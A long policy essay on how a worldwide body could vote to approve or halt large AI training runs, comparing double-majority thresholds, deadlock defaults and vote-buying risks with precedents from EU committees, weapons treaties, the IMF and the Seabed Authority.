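Small states are even less likely to form a bloc. The 97 least populous members include Switzerland, Singapore, Belarus, Nicaragua and Libya, which have little in common except size. Proposals could still fail the states test without such a bloc, because absent governments count against them. In the vote on the AI panel, 72 of the 193 members took no part, two voted against and two abstained. That makes 76 states that did not support it, 11 fewer than are needed to block a decision under the Lisbon thresholds. Some of the absent states may have been unable to vote, since the UN suspends the vote of members that fall two years behind with their contributions. A world body would need either better attendance or a rule that counted only the states taking part.

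In November 2026 a committee of the Assembly voted on a more divisive text, a draft resolution on the UN's role in governing non-military AI. Russia proposed it, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 over American and EU objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EconoTimes gives 47 abstentions and Kommersant gives 42. The draft would have failed under either double majority on the states test alone, because 79 is well short of 97. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

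The population test would have mattered most in a vote on 1 December 2025, when the Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons systems that use AI. The United Nations recorded 118 votes in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France were the only members of the American group of 33 to vote no. Russia and North Korea were also among the nine. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

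With 118 supporters, the resolution would have passed the states test under both versions. But it would have failed the Lisbon population test, which requires 65%. On 2026 populations, the nine opponents have 8.9% of the members' people, and China, India and Pakistan, which also did not vote yes, have another 38.1%, so the supporters had at most 53%. The resolution would very likely have failed the simple double majority too, because the supporters' share falls to half or less if the other 63 states that did not vote yes have at least about 246 million people between them.

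Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so governments lose little by abstaining or staying away. They might bargain harder and attend more often if the vote could stop a training run in their own country. Even so, the vote on nuclear weapons shows that a population block would need little coordination. China, India and Pakistan did not have to agree with the nine opponents, or with one another, about what was wrong with the text. Under the Lisbon thresholds, their three abstentions plus one from any other state would have defeated it.

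## What happens to a training run when neither side has enough votes?

As the five-state example showed, a blocking minority can prevent a training run that needs approval, or protect one that may continue unless the body orders a halt. In a worldwide body, the side with far more support can still lose if the default is against it.

Suppose a worldwide body with the Lisbon thresholds considers a single run, and its 193 members divide like this:

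| Position | States | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Want the run stopped | 110 | 55% |
| Want it to go ahead | 60 | 30% |
| Abstain | 23 | 15% |

If the run needs approval, the motion to approve it gets 60 states with 30% of the people and fails, so the run cannot start. If the run is allowed unless the body stops it, the motion to stop it gets 110 states with 55% of the people. That is enough states but too few people, so the run goes ahead, even though the governments against it represent nearly twice as many people as those in favour. If the two sides' votes were swapped, a rule requiring approval would block a run supported by governments representing most of the world's people.

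High thresholds make deadlocks more common. If each government voted by coin toss, neither a proposal nor its opposite would pass in about 74% of EU votes, and the default would apply. The default would apply in about 96% of votes in a worldwide body with the same thresholds, and in about 40% under a simple double majority.

### How the EU deals with a deadlock

EU governments use the Lisbon rule in two settings with different defaults. When ministers in the Council cannot agree on a law, there is no new law. But existing laws leave many detailed decisions to the Commission, such as whether to approve a pesticide, and committees of national representatives supervise those decisions. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011) sets out how. Under its main procedure, the Commission submits a draft, the committee votes, and there are three possible results:

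- If a qualified majority supports the draft, the Commission must adopt it.
- If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it.
- If there is no qualified majority either way, the committee has given "no opinion", and the Commission may adopt the draft.

For some subjects, including health and safety, a "no opinion" result stops the draft at this stage. The Commission can take it to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote again, usually through more senior officials. If they deadlock again, the Commission may adopt the draft.

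A draft is much harder to stop than a law because a blocking minority is not enough. In the appeal committee, opponents normally need 15 states with 65% of the population.

This default is meant to ensure that somebody carries out the laws already passed, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017). Before 2011 the Commission had to adopt a draft after a deadlock. It can now choose whether to adopt the draft, but it must still decide, because a company that applies to sell a product has a right to an answer. Under the older rules, the EU's General Court found that the Commission had failed to act when it stopped pursuing an authorisation after a deadlock.

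The regulation makes an exception for definitive multilateral safeguard measures, which restrict imports of a product from many countries. The Commission can adopt one only if a qualified majority supports it. If the appeal committee deadlocks, the Commission may therefore authorise a weedkiller but cannot impose these import restrictions, although the voters and the thresholds are the same.

### The glyphosate votes of 2023

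Glyphosate is the active substance in the most widely used weedkiller. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable human carcinogen in 2015, but the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies have not. Glyphosate's EU approval was due to expire on 15 December 2023, and the Commission proposed to renew it for ten years. On 13 October, the governments' experts reached no qualified majority for or against the proposal. The appeal committee voted on the same text on 16 November with the same result, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* (2023).

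Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) reported that Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against renewal, while Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium abstained. Spain, Poland and Sweden were among the supporters. The three opponents have about 3% of the EU's population. The five abstaining countries have more than 53%, so neither side could have reached 65% whatever the other governments did.

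If this had been a vote on a law in the Council, the five abstentions would have defeated it, but in the appeal committee they left the decision to the Commission. On 28 November, the Commission renewed the approval until 15 December 2033.

The default also affected the bargaining. France wanted a seven-year renewal and abstained, but the Commission kept to ten years. A spokesman said that changing the text was legally possible but would still need a qualified majority, and the chief spokesman added that there was no time left before the deadline. Two years later, Italy won concessions by withholding its support for the Mercosur agreement, because the Council could not proceed without a qualified majority, whereas the Commission had been able to renew glyphosate without one.

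The Commission does not always use that advantage to the full. In 2017 it cut a proposed ten-year renewal to five years to win enough support. The 2023 renewal carries conditions, including maximum doses and a ban on using glyphosate to dry crops before harvest. DW's *EU extends approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by 10 years* quotes the Commission as saying that ten years is well below the legal maximum. The Commission can also review the approval at any time, according to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023).

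### Genetically modified crops

Votes on genetically modified crops normally end in deadlock. In its 2017 proposal, the European Commission reported that governments had never reached a qualified majority for or against authorising such a crop, or food and feed made from one.

The same pattern held in 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) lists ten draft authorisations for genetically modified maize, cotton and other crops. Each ended in "no opinion" in the first committee and again on appeal, and the Commission adopted all ten. These were the only deadlocks that year in the health and food safety committees, which gave 1,066 positive opinions, 415 of them on human medicines, and no negative ones.

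A second vote, in the appeal committee, rarely breaks the deadlock. From 2011 to 2015, the committee deadlocked in 36 of its 40 cases. It deadlocked in all 12 cases in 2018, according to Parltrack, and the Commission adopted 11 of those drafts that year. In 2024 the committee deadlocked in all 11 of its cases, and the Commission adopted every draft.

The European Parliament passed resolutions against seven of the ten crop authorisations in November 2024, after the Commission had adopted them. Under the regulation, Parliament can object that the Commission has exceeded its powers. The Commission must then review its decision but can keep it.

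Deadlocks made up only about 2% of committee opinions in 2015. An AI body might deadlock more often, because the largest training runs would probably resemble genetically modified crops more than routine medicines, in that there would be few of them and governments would disagree about whether to allow them at all. The default could then settle most of the cases the body existed to decide.

### The failed reform

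In 2016 Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the Commission, complained that governments could not decide on glyphosate and that the rules forced the Commission to decide for them. He said "that is not democracy". The following year the Commission proposed four changes to the appeal committee. Only states voting yes or no would count towards the thresholds, provided that more than half of members took part. The committee would publish each government's vote. After a deadlock, the Commission could call a second meeting at ministerial level or ask the Council for a non-binding opinion.

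These changes were meant to make governments take a position, and none would have altered the default. Had the first been in force in November 2023, it would very probably have turned the glyphosate deadlock into an approval, because removing the abstentions would have left three small states opposing a large majority of those still counted. The supporters would have needed no additional votes, even though they represented no more than 44% of the EU's population. Glyphosate would have received the same renewal, but the governments would have shared responsibility for it.

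Parliament adopted an amended version of the proposal by 429 votes to 85 in December 2020 (European Parliament, *Mechanisms for control by Member States*, 2020). According to European Sources Online, the proposal met considerable opposition in the Council, which never agreed on a position. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, an explanation that European Law Blog's *The Proposal to Reform Comitology is Dead. Long Live Comitology!* (2025) calls "rather succinct". The withdrawal became official that October. Some governments probably preferred the existing system, which lets them abstain from voting on an unpopular product and leave the Commission to take the blame.

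The European Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) also lists a 2015 proposal that would have let each country restrict genetically modified food on its territory. Countries can already opt out of growing genetically modified crops, and they decide for themselves whether to authorise weedkillers that contain glyphosate. These choices make it easier to accept losing a vote. A government that lost a vote on a training run would have no similar protection, because a dangerous model it refused to host could still harm it from abroad.

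### Fines that stand unless governments reject them

The EU went further in supervising the budgets of countries that use the euro. Under a 2011 regulation, the Commission can recommend a fine for a government that fails to correct an excessive deficit. The Council is deemed to have adopted the fine unless it rejects the recommendation by qualified majority within ten days, a rule called reversed qualified majority. Only the other euro countries vote.

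Suppose the Commission wanted to fine Portugal. In an ordinary vote, Germany, France and one other euro country could block the fine, because together they have more than 35% of the relevant population. Under the reversed rule, the same three countries could ensure the fine went through, because the others could not reach the 65% needed to reject it.

The rule was adopted because governments were reluctant to punish one another, but it protects only the penalties that the Commission is willing to recommend. When Spain and Portugal missed their deficit targets in 2016, the Commission recommended that neither pay a fine, and the Council agreed. An AI agency's order to halt a training run could similarly stand unless a double majority overruled it. Governments that wanted runs to continue would then focus on influencing who headed the agency.

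### Inspections under two weapons treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty have opposite defaults for short-notice inspections. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and the inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it within 12 hours. To stop it, three-quarters of all Council members must find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, according to the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Neither the country that requested the inspection nor the country under suspicion can vote.

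The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. It decides most other matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to *Executive Council*, a page from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. The negotiators therefore made stopping an inspection harder than most other decisions.

Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection needs approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council.

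| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| If the council reaches no decision | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Fewest members who can ensure an inspection | 11 | 30 |
| Fewest members who can prevent one | 31 | 22 |

(The figures for chemical weapons assume that neither country involved sits on the Council. If both do, only 39 members can vote, and nine are enough to ensure that the inspection takes place.)

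If about half of each council wanted an inspection, the chemical weapons inspection would go ahead and the nuclear test inspection would not. Under the test-ban treaty, the default changes once inspectors have arrived. They must send a progress report within 25 days of the inspection's approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all council members votes to end it. Opponents therefore need 26 votes to end an inspection that they could have prevented with 22.

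Experience with these rules is limited. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. But the chemical weapons rule suits AI inspections better than the test-ban rule, since a training run may last only a few months and evidence on a computer can disappear faster than a chemical plant. It also bars the countries involved from voting, which would help because a large state with a vote might need only a few partners to keep inspectors out. Both AI treaty drafts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead require a vote to start an inspection.

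### Which default would suit a training run?

The main argument for requiring approval is that a mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken approval. Members can approve a run next year that they refused this year, but they may not be able to undo the effects of a dangerous model, especially if somebody has copied its weights. By contrast, the Commission can withdraw its approval of glyphosate and farmers can stop spraying, although this would not reverse harm already done.

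The case for delaying a run depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. Let *p* be the probability that a run leads to disaster, *H* the harm if it does, and *B* the benefit lost through delay if the run would have been safe. Allowing the run has an expected loss of *pH*, and delaying it has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Delay has the lower expected loss when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*). This threshold is about 0.1% if the harm would be a thousand times the lost benefit, and about 9% if it would be ten times the lost benefit.

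The calculation cannot settle the argument, because governments deadlocked over a run probably disagree about *p* and *H*. It does explain why someone who thinks AI could kill everyone and someone who expects ordinary industrial accidents will want different defaults, even if they trust the same voting rule.

Requiring approval also makes verification easier. Before a run starts, the developer has the training code, data and test results, and has a strong reason to share them if it cannot proceed otherwise. Under the If Anyone Builds It treaty, failing to give inspectors enough access to the data is a reason to refuse a run. If developers may train until the body stops them, other governments have to find the evidence and win a vote before the run ends, so the developer gains by giving slow or incomplete answers.

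However, a refusal by default can deprive people of useful medicines, cheaper services or better scientific tools when nobody has shown that the run was dangerous. If attendance were slightly lower than in the UN vote on the AI panel, governments with no interest in AI could prevent a run by staying away, even if few others opposed it.

Requiring approval also lets a group block a run that it does not consider dangerous until it gets something else it wants, such as money, chips or a vote on an unrelated dispute. Countries without AI companies could hold out for a long time, because they would lose little from the delay.

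If runs were allowed by default, a blocking minority could protect every run, or demand payment for agreeing to stop one. The side content with the default has the bargaining advantage. Allowing runs by default therefore moves the opportunity for hostage-taking to the developer's side, though the governments on that side might be less willing to wait if they also feared the model.

The EU lets the Commission decide after a deadlock, which avoids both automatic refusal and automatic permission. This works tolerably for pesticides because the Commission has scientific agencies, must answer to courts, and is not the agent of any one government. An AI body's director-general might have none of these advantages. If the body's votes ended in deadlock as often as EU votes on genetically modified crops do, the director-general would decide nearly every disputed run, and the double majority would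 serve only as a rarely used way to overrule those decisions.

A body could also set different defaults for different runs. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty does this with its 30-day rule for smaller runs and its ban on larger ones. Two-thirds of its council can also vote to presume approval of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP for particular activities, such as medical technology. This would be a sensible way to lose fewer benefits to caution if the members could agree on what belonged in each category. Members could then block one another in the votes that set the categories instead of in votes on individual runs.

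### Different majorities for starting and stopping

The body need not use the same majority to start a run and to stop one. Suppose that 120 states with 68% of the population approve a run under the Lisbon thresholds, and 73 states with 32% oppose it. Halfway through, a test produces a worrying result, and ten states with 10% of the population change their minds. Now 83 states with 42% of the population favour stopping.

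If stopping a run also requires 55% of the states and 65% of the population, the run continues, although it no longer has enough support to win approval. Its opponents need another 24 states and 23 percentage points of the population to stop it. The developer would have a reason to seek approval early, before the tests most likely to worry people.

The body could instead let any group large enough to have blocked the approval stop the run later. In this example, that would take 87 states, or at least four states with more than 35% of the people. The original 73 opponents could not stop the run the next day, because they had too few states and less than 35% of the people, but the run would stop once enough supporters changed their minds.

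The drawback of the lower threshold is that a government whose vote kept the opponents just short of 35% could threaten to change sides during a run, when thousands of expensive chips were in use and the developer had much more to lose than before it began. Companies might also hesitate to build large data centres if a change of government in one country could stop their work.

Restricting the grounds for a halt would help with this, as the chemical weapons treaty restricts the grounds for cancelling an inspection. Members might have to cite a failed safety test, a security breach or a false statement in the application. Someone independent would have to judge whether those grounds existed, or a government could use them as a pretext.

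An AI agency could use emergency powers to halt a training run first and let its members vote afterwards. The European Commission has similar powers. Where an EU law permits it, the Commission can adopt an urgent measure immediately, normally for no more than six months. It must submit the measure to a committee of member governments within 14 days, and under the main procedure it must repeal the measure if a qualified majority opposes it.

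That vote might also end in deadlock, so the founders would still have to decide what happens when the emergency order expires. If the run could resume automatically, a blocking minority could protect it again, though only after a delay. If the run had to stay halted until the members approved it, a blocking minority could make a temporary halt permanent. The *If Anyone Builds It* treaty takes the stricter course. A country must halt any run on its territory that is discovered to be above the treaty's limits, and the run can resume only with the agency's approval.

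## Can counting population restrain those who hold the computing power?

An order to halt a training run works only if the country that hosts the computers enforces it. One country, with about 4% of the world's people, has most of the world's AI computing power. A state in that position could dominate an oversight body in four ways: passing decisions alone, blocking them alone, controlling which proposals come to a vote, and acting outside the body.

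Under a worldwide double majority, the United States could not pass or block a decision alone, but the population test adds little to this restraint. The United States would have 0.5% of the votes under one state, one vote, and 4.2% if votes were weighted by population. The population test also gives it another way to block a decision. With only a states test at the EU's 55% threshold, it would need 86 other states to vote no. With a population test as well, it could instead block with India, China and any fourth state.

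The population test mainly stops many small states from outvoting a few populous ones. It protects India and China much more than it restrains the United States.

### Where the people and the computers are

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. It bases these estimates on customs records and figures for domestic chip production.

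| | Share of people in UN member states | Share of AI computing power since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | 72% |
| China | 17.1% | About 10% |
| Everyone else | 78.7% | About 18% |

Per person, the United States has about 30 times as much computing power as China and 75 times as much as the rest of the world. The gap is growing. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, using Epoch AI's figures, that the American share of new computing power reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

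Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That is a median estimate, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the 10% figure left out all of these chips, adding the median estimate would raise China's share to about 15%, still slightly below its share of the world's population.

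China is closer to the United States in the number of models it produces. American organisations released 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese ones 35, according to *Research and Development*, part of Stanford HAI's yearly survey. Poleg, who charts Epoch's database of notable models, points out that the two countries also account for nearly all of those models' estimated training computation.

India would have the most weight under a population test, with 17.9% of the population, yet it is one of 191 states that share the remaining 18% of the computing power. Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil would also gain. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000), an article on voting in international organisations, makes a reasonable argument for this, which is that a typical decision affects a populous state more because more people there live with the consequences. If a dangerous model could harm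 anyone, counting people is a fair way to represent those at risk, although most of them would not have to obey the decision.

If every country except the United States joined an oversight body, its members would control about 28% of the world's AI computing power. If China also stayed out, they would control 18%, though they would have 79% of the world's population. They could then pass a ban unanimously and still leave more than four-fifths of the computing power untouched.

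A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This gives Taiwan more influence over the supply of computing power than any other place. But Taiwan has no seat at the UN, so a body with the UN's membership would give it no vote and would not count its 23 million people toward the population majority.

### Companies without votes

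Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. (That figure excludes smuggled chips. It also measures who owns the chips and not where they are, and some American companies run data centres abroad.)

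None of these companies would have a vote, but they influence governments that would. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) points out that governments regulate AI companies but also depend on them for their own operations, and sometimes for investment and taxes. During the dispute over the EU's AI Act, pressure from domestic companies helped turn the governments of three large member states against rules for the most capable models.

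A worldwide body would give companies many more governments to approach. A company that wanted its training run approved could offer a country of two million people a data centre, jobs or cheap access to its models without mentioning the vote. That country's government would count as much as India's on the states test.

Companies would not always lobby for more training. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow its own work but not that of the others, and that the same is true of countries. A company might therefore welcome a rule that also bound its competitors, though it would presumably try to have the rule written to restrict them more.

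### What a small state's vote costs

Under a states test, every government has a full vote even on matters it may care little about. According to *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008), this gives small countries a strong incentive to sell their votes. Poor countries have a further reason to sell, because a given payment is worth more to them. In return, the seller may receive aid, a loan, or the continuation of aid that the buyer threatens to withdraw. Often it receives a vote on another issue.

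The best-known measurements come from the UN Security Council. Ten of its 15 members serve two-year terms and cannot serve two in a row, so researchers can compare the same country with and without a vote. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker did this in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), using aid records going back to the 1940s. They found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59% while the country sat on the Council, and UN aid rose by 8%. The extra American aid averaged about $16 million a year, and about $45 million in years when the Council was prominent in the news. American aid rose around the time a country won its seat and fell back soon after the term ended, which is hard to explain by any change in the country's needs.

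*Global Horse Trading* (2009), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland, found a similar pattern across 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries were more likely to take part in an IMF lending programme while on the Council. Neither finding proves that the money changed a particular vote, because a donor might pay for goodwill or reward a government that would have agreed anyway. In some cases, though, the link is plain. The United States cancelled about $70 million in aid to Yemen after it voted against authorising force to expel Iraq from Kuwait in 1990.

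The International Whaling Commission is closer to a worldwide AI body, because any country can join, even landlocked ones such as Mongolia and Mali, and each member has one vote. Japan, which wanted to end the ban on commercial whaling, gave fisheries aid to many of the small states that voted with it. Conservation groups accused Japan of buying votes, which it denied. In 2006 Japan's side won a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary, by 33 votes to 32. Opponents of whaling had also recruited new members before the Commission adopted the ban in 1982.

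The whaling votes are weaker evidence than the Security Council case, because a country's fishing industry might explain both why it receives Japanese aid and why it shares Japan's views. The declaration also had no practical effect, since lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes.

Buying enough states' votes to block a decision could be cheap. At $45 million each, the 87 votes needed under the Lisbon thresholds would cost roughly $3.9 billion a year. Prices have risen since that study, sellers might ask for more once they knew their votes were needed, and some small states are rich. But Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Even at ten times the price, the votes would cost less than a tenth of that.

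A government buying votes would seldom need all 87. So many members missed the UN's vote on its AI panel that, under the Lisbon thresholds, a government could have defeated the proposal by persuading 11 more to stay away. Eldar notes that the risk to a country's reputation discourages vote-trading somewhat. But a country takes much less of that risk when its delegate is absent than when its delegate votes no.

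The population test makes it harder to buy a majority, but it doesn't stop a buyer from blocking a proposal. Small states' votes are not enough to pass one, and India's vote is unlikely to be for sale for $45 million. But a buyer who wants to block a proposal only has to defeat one of the two tests, and can choose the cheaper one. Depending on what happens when no proposal passes, this could help a government trying to hold back a foreign competitor, or a rich country or company protecting its own training run.

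Eldar does not think the evidence justifies a ban on vote-trading. When states are supposed to vote for their own interests, as in trade negotiations, vote-trading lets those who care most about an issue get their way on it and compensate the others. Vote-trading is more dangerous when states are supposed to judge what is good for everyone, but even then it can help if a government that wants a good decision offers a selfish minority something in return to stop blocking it.

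Whether a training run is safe enough is a question of judgement, and a small state with no AI industry may have no strong opinion about it. According to Eldar, vote-buying does most harm in such cases, because a buyer with a bad cause meets little resistance. But the same governments could be paid to stop obstructing a sensible safety rule, so the effect would depend on which side was able and willing to pay.

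### Who decides what comes to a vote

Members can vote only on the proposals put to them. In the EU, the Commission writes nearly all of these. Under Article 293 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council generally needs unanimity to amend a Commission proposal against the Commission's wishes, while a double majority is enough to adopt it unchanged. The Commission can also alter or withdraw its proposal before the Council has acted.

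The power to draft proposals can matter more than the voting thresholds. Suppose the limit on training runs is 10²⁶ FLOP and the secretariat of an AI body wants to lower it. The state whose support would complete the double majority prefers 10²⁴ and judges other limits by how many factors of ten they are from that figure. If members can only accept or reject the secretariat's text, this state will accept any limit between 10²² and 10²⁶, because the present limit is as far from 10²⁴ as 10²² is. States that want a stricter limit than this state does will accept it too.

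A strict secretariat could therefore obtain a limit just above 10²², while a lenient one could propose a nominal reduction or nothing. The same members voting under the same rule could end up with limits that differ by a factor of nearly ten thousand. If members were free to amend the text, the limit would probably end up close to 10²⁴.

Changing the population test would change which state completed the majority, and so which limits could pass, but not who chooses among them. A government that expected to lose votes would therefore do better to bargain over who runs the secretariat and who can submit proposals. Letting any sizeable group of members propose an alternative text would weaken the secretariat's control, though it would also lengthen meetings.

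There are still reasons to want a strong secretariat. Forethought summarises a survey in which about 1,000 delegates to some 50 international organisations thought that organisations with autonomous secretariats were better at solving problems. If a secretariat needed its largest members' approval for every proposal, those members could easily control it.

AI developers would also control part of the agenda. Members would vote on a training run only if a developer applied for one, and the developer would choose its size, location, timing and safety measures. A company could present the body with a nearly finished data centre that had cost tens of billions of dollars and would stand idle if the members refused. It could also apply for a larger run than it needed and then accept a compromise. Under any voting rule, the body could reject the application but could not make the company propose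 a safer one.

### The cost of being outvoted

A state can avoid being outvoted by not joining. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, explain the choice of voting rule as a balance between decision costs and exploitation costs. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach a decision, and the loss when members fail to agree. Exploitation costs fall on members that others can outvote. Requiring a larger majority raises decision costs, because more states have to agree, and lowers exploitation costs, because the majority can override fewer states.

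In an AI body the two costs would fall on different countries. If the others voted to stop a training run, the United States would lose a great deal, while a country with no frontier developers would lose little. If the United States worried only about foreign models, joining would give it a share of control over the 28% of the world's computing power held by other countries, in return for letting them vote on its own 72%. For China the figures are roughly 90% and 10%, so it would gain more from joining. An American government would find joining attractive only if it also feared what its own companies might build, or thought its lead would not last.

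Posner and Sykes predict that groups whose members have similar interests will accept decisions by smaller majorities, because each member risks less by being outvoted. On that reasoning, a worldwide AI body should have a rule close to unanimity. They don't think any existing voting system does well at both allowing efficient decisions and protecting members' legitimate interests. In their view, the main difficulty is intellectual rather than political, because nobody has found a system that does both.

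Powerful states have often accepted equal voting when losing a vote could do them little harm. Forethought notes that they let the UN General Assembly decide by majority but made sure that most of its resolutions would not bind them. Western governments never established the International Trade Organization, partly because its votes were not weighted in their favour. But they joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which also gave each member one vote, because it was mainly a negotiating forum and was easy to leave.

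The ease of leaving became important in the 1990s, when some members resisted new trade commitments. The largest economies withdrew from the old agreement and signed a new one, which created the World Trade Organization. Every other member then had to accept the new terms or lose its trading rights with those economies. The large economies prevailed without outvoting anyone, by moving access to their markets to another organisation. States with most of the world's AI models and chips could do the same with access to those.

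Large states can also use money to change how a body makes decisions. In 1985, when the United States paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget, Congress passed the Kassebaum Amendment, which limited the American share to a fifth unless the UN weighted votes on its budget by contribution. The UN did not adopt weighted voting, but in 1986 it agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which gave the largest contributors much of what they wanted. As *Reconciling Power and Equality* puts it, a body's formal decisions "cannot depart too far from the underlying power relationships".

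In 2018, members of the Whaling Commission voted 41 to 27 against Japan's plan to allow some commercial whaling. Japan had spent years recruiting allies but still lacked the three-quarters majority it needed. Withdrawing did not require a majority, and the following year Japan left the commission and resumed whaling in its own waters.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that their treaties were more likely to include an exit clause if members decided by majority or weighted vote than if decisions had to be unanimous. They interpret the clause as insurance for weak states, which fear that strong ones will later change the policy. In an AI body, an exit clause would be most useful to the strongest state, because the United States could train whatever it liked after leaving, while a country without chips would gain very little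 freedom.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment, and a permanent member of the Security Council could not use its veto to escape it.

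The United States then had the only atomic bombs and would have kept them until the controls were in place. It could count on the votes of most UN members, so it risked little by giving up the veto. The Soviet Union expected to be outvoted and insisted on keeping its veto. It also wanted nuclear weapons banned first. On 30 December 1946 the Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without the agreement of the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

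The veto may not have been decisive, because Stalin already had a weapons programme and would probably have refused foreign inspectors under any voting rule. The ten votes achieved little without the agreement of the government that the plan most needed to restrain, and a population test would not have changed that.

The country that leads in the technology can no longer expect to win votes. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the UN's AI panel, which can't bind anyone. An American government deciding whether to join an AI body with real powers would see its position as closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1946, which expected to be outvoted.

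Guerreschi, who leads a campaign called the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, accepts that much. He argues that a treaty signed by 100 countries would not matter without the United States and China, and that neither is likely to join one that somebody else leads. His campaign therefore tries to persuade people close to President Trump that the two countries should lead it together.

### Chambers at the Seabed Authority

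The International Seabed Authority tried to reassure powerful states without giving them a veto. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created it to license mining beneath international waters. Until then, any state had free access to the deep seabed (Braeuninger and Koenig 2000). Many governments feared that a few rich countries would take most of the minerals, but industrialised states opposed the new regime.

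In 1994 governments rewrote the Authority's rules. The changes were necessary to make the regime acceptable to more countries, according to Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*. The Authority has a Council of 36 members, with separate groups, called chambers, for different interests:

- four of the largest consumers of the minerals found on the seabed
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
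- four exporters of the same minerals from mines on land
- developing countries from among the remaining 24 members

A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the Council, and it fails if a majority of any one chamber opposes it. If all 36 members vote, blocking a decision takes 13 votes in the Council as a whole but only three in a four-member chamber. Bräuninger compared the likely results with and without chambers for 1996 to 2002 and found that decisions made with chambers were more likely to be stable.

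The United States has still not joined, although membership would have guaranteed it a seat among the large consumers, where it could have blocked a decision with any two of the other three. Forethought attributes this to the lack of weighted voting. In a passage quoted in *Lit review of some international organisations*, the forum version of Forethought's survey, Posner and Sykes find it puzzling. They suggest that the American government may have expected so much deadlock that nobody could mine, or feared having to share more revenue than it wanted. Since seabed mining was not yet profitable, it also had little to lose by holding out for better terms.

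American domestic politics explains at least part of why the United States has not joined. The Clinton administration signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, and the Senate has never approved it. UNCLOS Debate's *Voting in ISA already beset by corruption and vote dilution* lists opponents' arguments that American companies would pay royalties for the Authority to distribute to other countries, perhaps against American interests, and that countries with mines on land would have the same voting rights as the United States. The near-veto that satisfied the president's negotiators did not persuade enough senators, and an AI treaty would need the same two-thirds vote.

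In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters, and a mining company applied within days. Members of the International Seabed Authority could object, but they could not stop the permitting by voting.

Holding out for better terms would be riskier with AI than it was with the seabed, where the minerals stayed in place while governments argued. If a country refused to join an AI body, its competitors could keep training models too, though a country that was already ahead might prefer that.

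### The American veto at the IMF

The United States joined the International Monetary Fund, where money determines most of the votes. It held about 17% of them in 2014, according to Posner and Sykes. Most decisions need far less than unanimity, but a change to members' financial shares takes 85% of the votes, which lets the United States, and no other country, block it alone.

An amendment to the Fund's founding agreement needs a kind of double majority, made up of three-fifths of the members and 85% of the votes. The share of votes required was originally 80%. Members raised it in the 1970s to preserve the American veto, because the United States' economic weight was declining and its share of the votes, then approaching 20%, would soon have been too small to block an amendment.

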